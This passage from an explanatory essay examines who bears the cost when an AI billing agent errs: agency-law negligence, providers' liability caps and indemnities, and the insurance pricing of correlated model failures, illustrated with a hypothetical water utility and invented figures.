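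Agency law gives more guidance on when someone should be liable. American law holds a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising a representative, and Kolt proposes a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. A utility that let an untested agent send bills could be liable under such a rule. But agency law covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

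Agency law expects more care from representatives with special skills. Kolt fears that a higher standard for specialised AI agents would discourage companies such as OpenAI and Google from building them and leave the work to less wealthy developers. Those developers are the least likely to be able to pay when something goes wrong.

### What providers promise in their contracts

A wealthy provider can limit its liability by contract. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's business customers can recover at most the fees they paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits or lost data. ConductAtlas reports a similar 12-month limit in OpenAI's business terms, which also require disputes to go to arbitration, and quotes a clause in which OpenAI refuses all liability for beta services. It says individual users of OpenAI can recover what they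 paid in 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Providers can revise these terms, and large customers may negotiate better ones.

Suppose a fault in the AI agent's work overcharges 40,000 households. The water company refunds the money and also spends $200,000 on letters and phone calls, at $5 per household. If it paid the provider $20,000 over the past year, it can recover at most $20,000, a tenth of the cost of those letters and calls. The provider might also argue that this cost is an indirect loss, which the terms exclude.

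With this cap, the provider has about as much reason to protect the water company as a developer with only $20,000 in assets. Its liability adds up across customers, though. If the same fault hit 1,000 utilities, the provider would owe $20 million for $200 million of harm. A test that lowered the chance of the fault by 8 percentage points would prevent $16 million of expected harm but save the provider only $1.6 million in expected payments, so it would pay $1 million for the test but not $5 million. Fear of losing customers may persuade it to spend more.

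Providers accept more responsibility for disputes over intellectual property. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's losses from certain claims. Under Anthropic's business terms of June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, Anthropic and its customers give each other intellectual-property indemnities, and the terms' 12-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities. OpenAI's *Service Terms* extend its indemnity for Enterprise customers to certain claims about their use or distribution of the model's output. Such an indemnity could help the water company if a programmer claimed that its billing program copied her code, but not if the program sent out wrong bills.

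The water company may not have a contract with the model's provider. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bind Anthropic and its customer, which may be the developer that built the billing agent. Some developers pass the terms on. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that bind the buyer to Anthropic's terms. The buyer also acknowledges that it shouldn't rely on factual claims in the output without checking them independently. This is close to the opposite of a warranty, since it leaves the inspection to the buyer.

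A cap on the provider's liability can still be reasonable. The provider may not know whether a customer uses the agent to write a newsletter or to bill a city, whereas the customer knows and can limit the damage by trying new bills on a few hundred households first. If the provider covered every loss, careful customers would pay for the losses of careless ones. Outcome pricing doesn't cover the losses above the cap, because a provider that charges $1 for each question it resolves loses only that dollar when it gives a wrong answer, however much harm the answer does.

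### Insuring many customers of the same model

Catalini and colleagues predict that as AI agents become cheap and similar, providers will compete by offering much stronger guarantees on results. The researchers call this "Liability-as-a-Service". A provider would sell an "indemnified outcome", such as correct bills with compensation for any errors. It would need enough capital to pay for failures and good enough data to check the work cheaply. Catalini and colleagues think these requirements may concentrate the business, and the best human checkers, in a few large firms.

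Whether a firm pays for checks on its AI agents, or for a guarantee, depends partly on the law. A firm that bears little of the harm its agents cause has little reason to pay for either, but strict liability or compulsory insurance would give it one. The 12-month caps suggest that leading providers haven't made such guarantees part of their standard terms.

Another obstacle is that customers of the same model can all suffer the same failure at once. Kolt cites the point that developers can copy one trained system any number of times. Providers can also change a model for many customers at the same time. In its *Services Agreement*, OpenAI reserves the right to update its services periodically and promises notice if an update materially reduces what they can do, but it can't give notice of a fault it hasn't found.

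The table uses invented figures to show how this affects the price of insurance. An insurer covers 1,000 utilities, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It wants enough capital to pay every claim in at least 99.5% of years, and holding capital costs it 5% a year. The premium covers expected claims and the cost of the capital.

| | Separate mistakes | Ten models, each with 100 customers who fail together | One model whose customers all fail together |
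|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Capital needed | About $20 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of capital per year | $1 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| Premium per utility | $11,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |

The expected loss is the same in every column, but cover costs more than five times as much when a fault is shared as when mistakes are separate. Spreading the customers over ten models removes most of the extra cost, provided the models don't share faults, which they might if they have similar training data or rely on the same software.

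Insurers would also struggle to estimate how likely a shared fault is. A thousand utilities that make separate mistakes provide a thousand observations a year, but a year provides only one observation of whether a fault hits them all together. Five years without such a fault would be consistent with an annual chance of up to about 45%. Updates make the estimate harder still, because each one can introduce new faults. If the insurer relies on AI checks with the same blind spots as the model, it may also underestimate the risk.

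An insurer can be judgment-proof too. Suppose one holds only $20 million against the billion-dollar fault in the last column. Its expected payout is $200 per utility, because it can never pay more than $20 million. With another $1,000 per utility for the cost of capital, it could break even at a premium of $1,200 and undercut an honest competitor that charges $60,000. Its customers would probably not notice the shortfall until they all claimed in the same year. Regulators could require more capital. The insurer could instead exclude shared faults openly, but utilities would then have no cover for the failure that affects them all.

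Correlated failure weakens the prediction most for providers that insure their own agents. A provider knows its model best and can do the most to prevent faults, but all its customers use that model, so it can't spread the risk. An independent insurer can cover customers of many models but sees less of how carefully each provider works. As a compromise, the provider could pay the first part of every loss, to give it a reason to be careful, and an insurer that covers several models could pay the rest. If the provider paid the first $50,000 of each utility's loss, it would owe $50 million after a fault that hit all 1,000 utilities, and the insurer would still owe $950 million.
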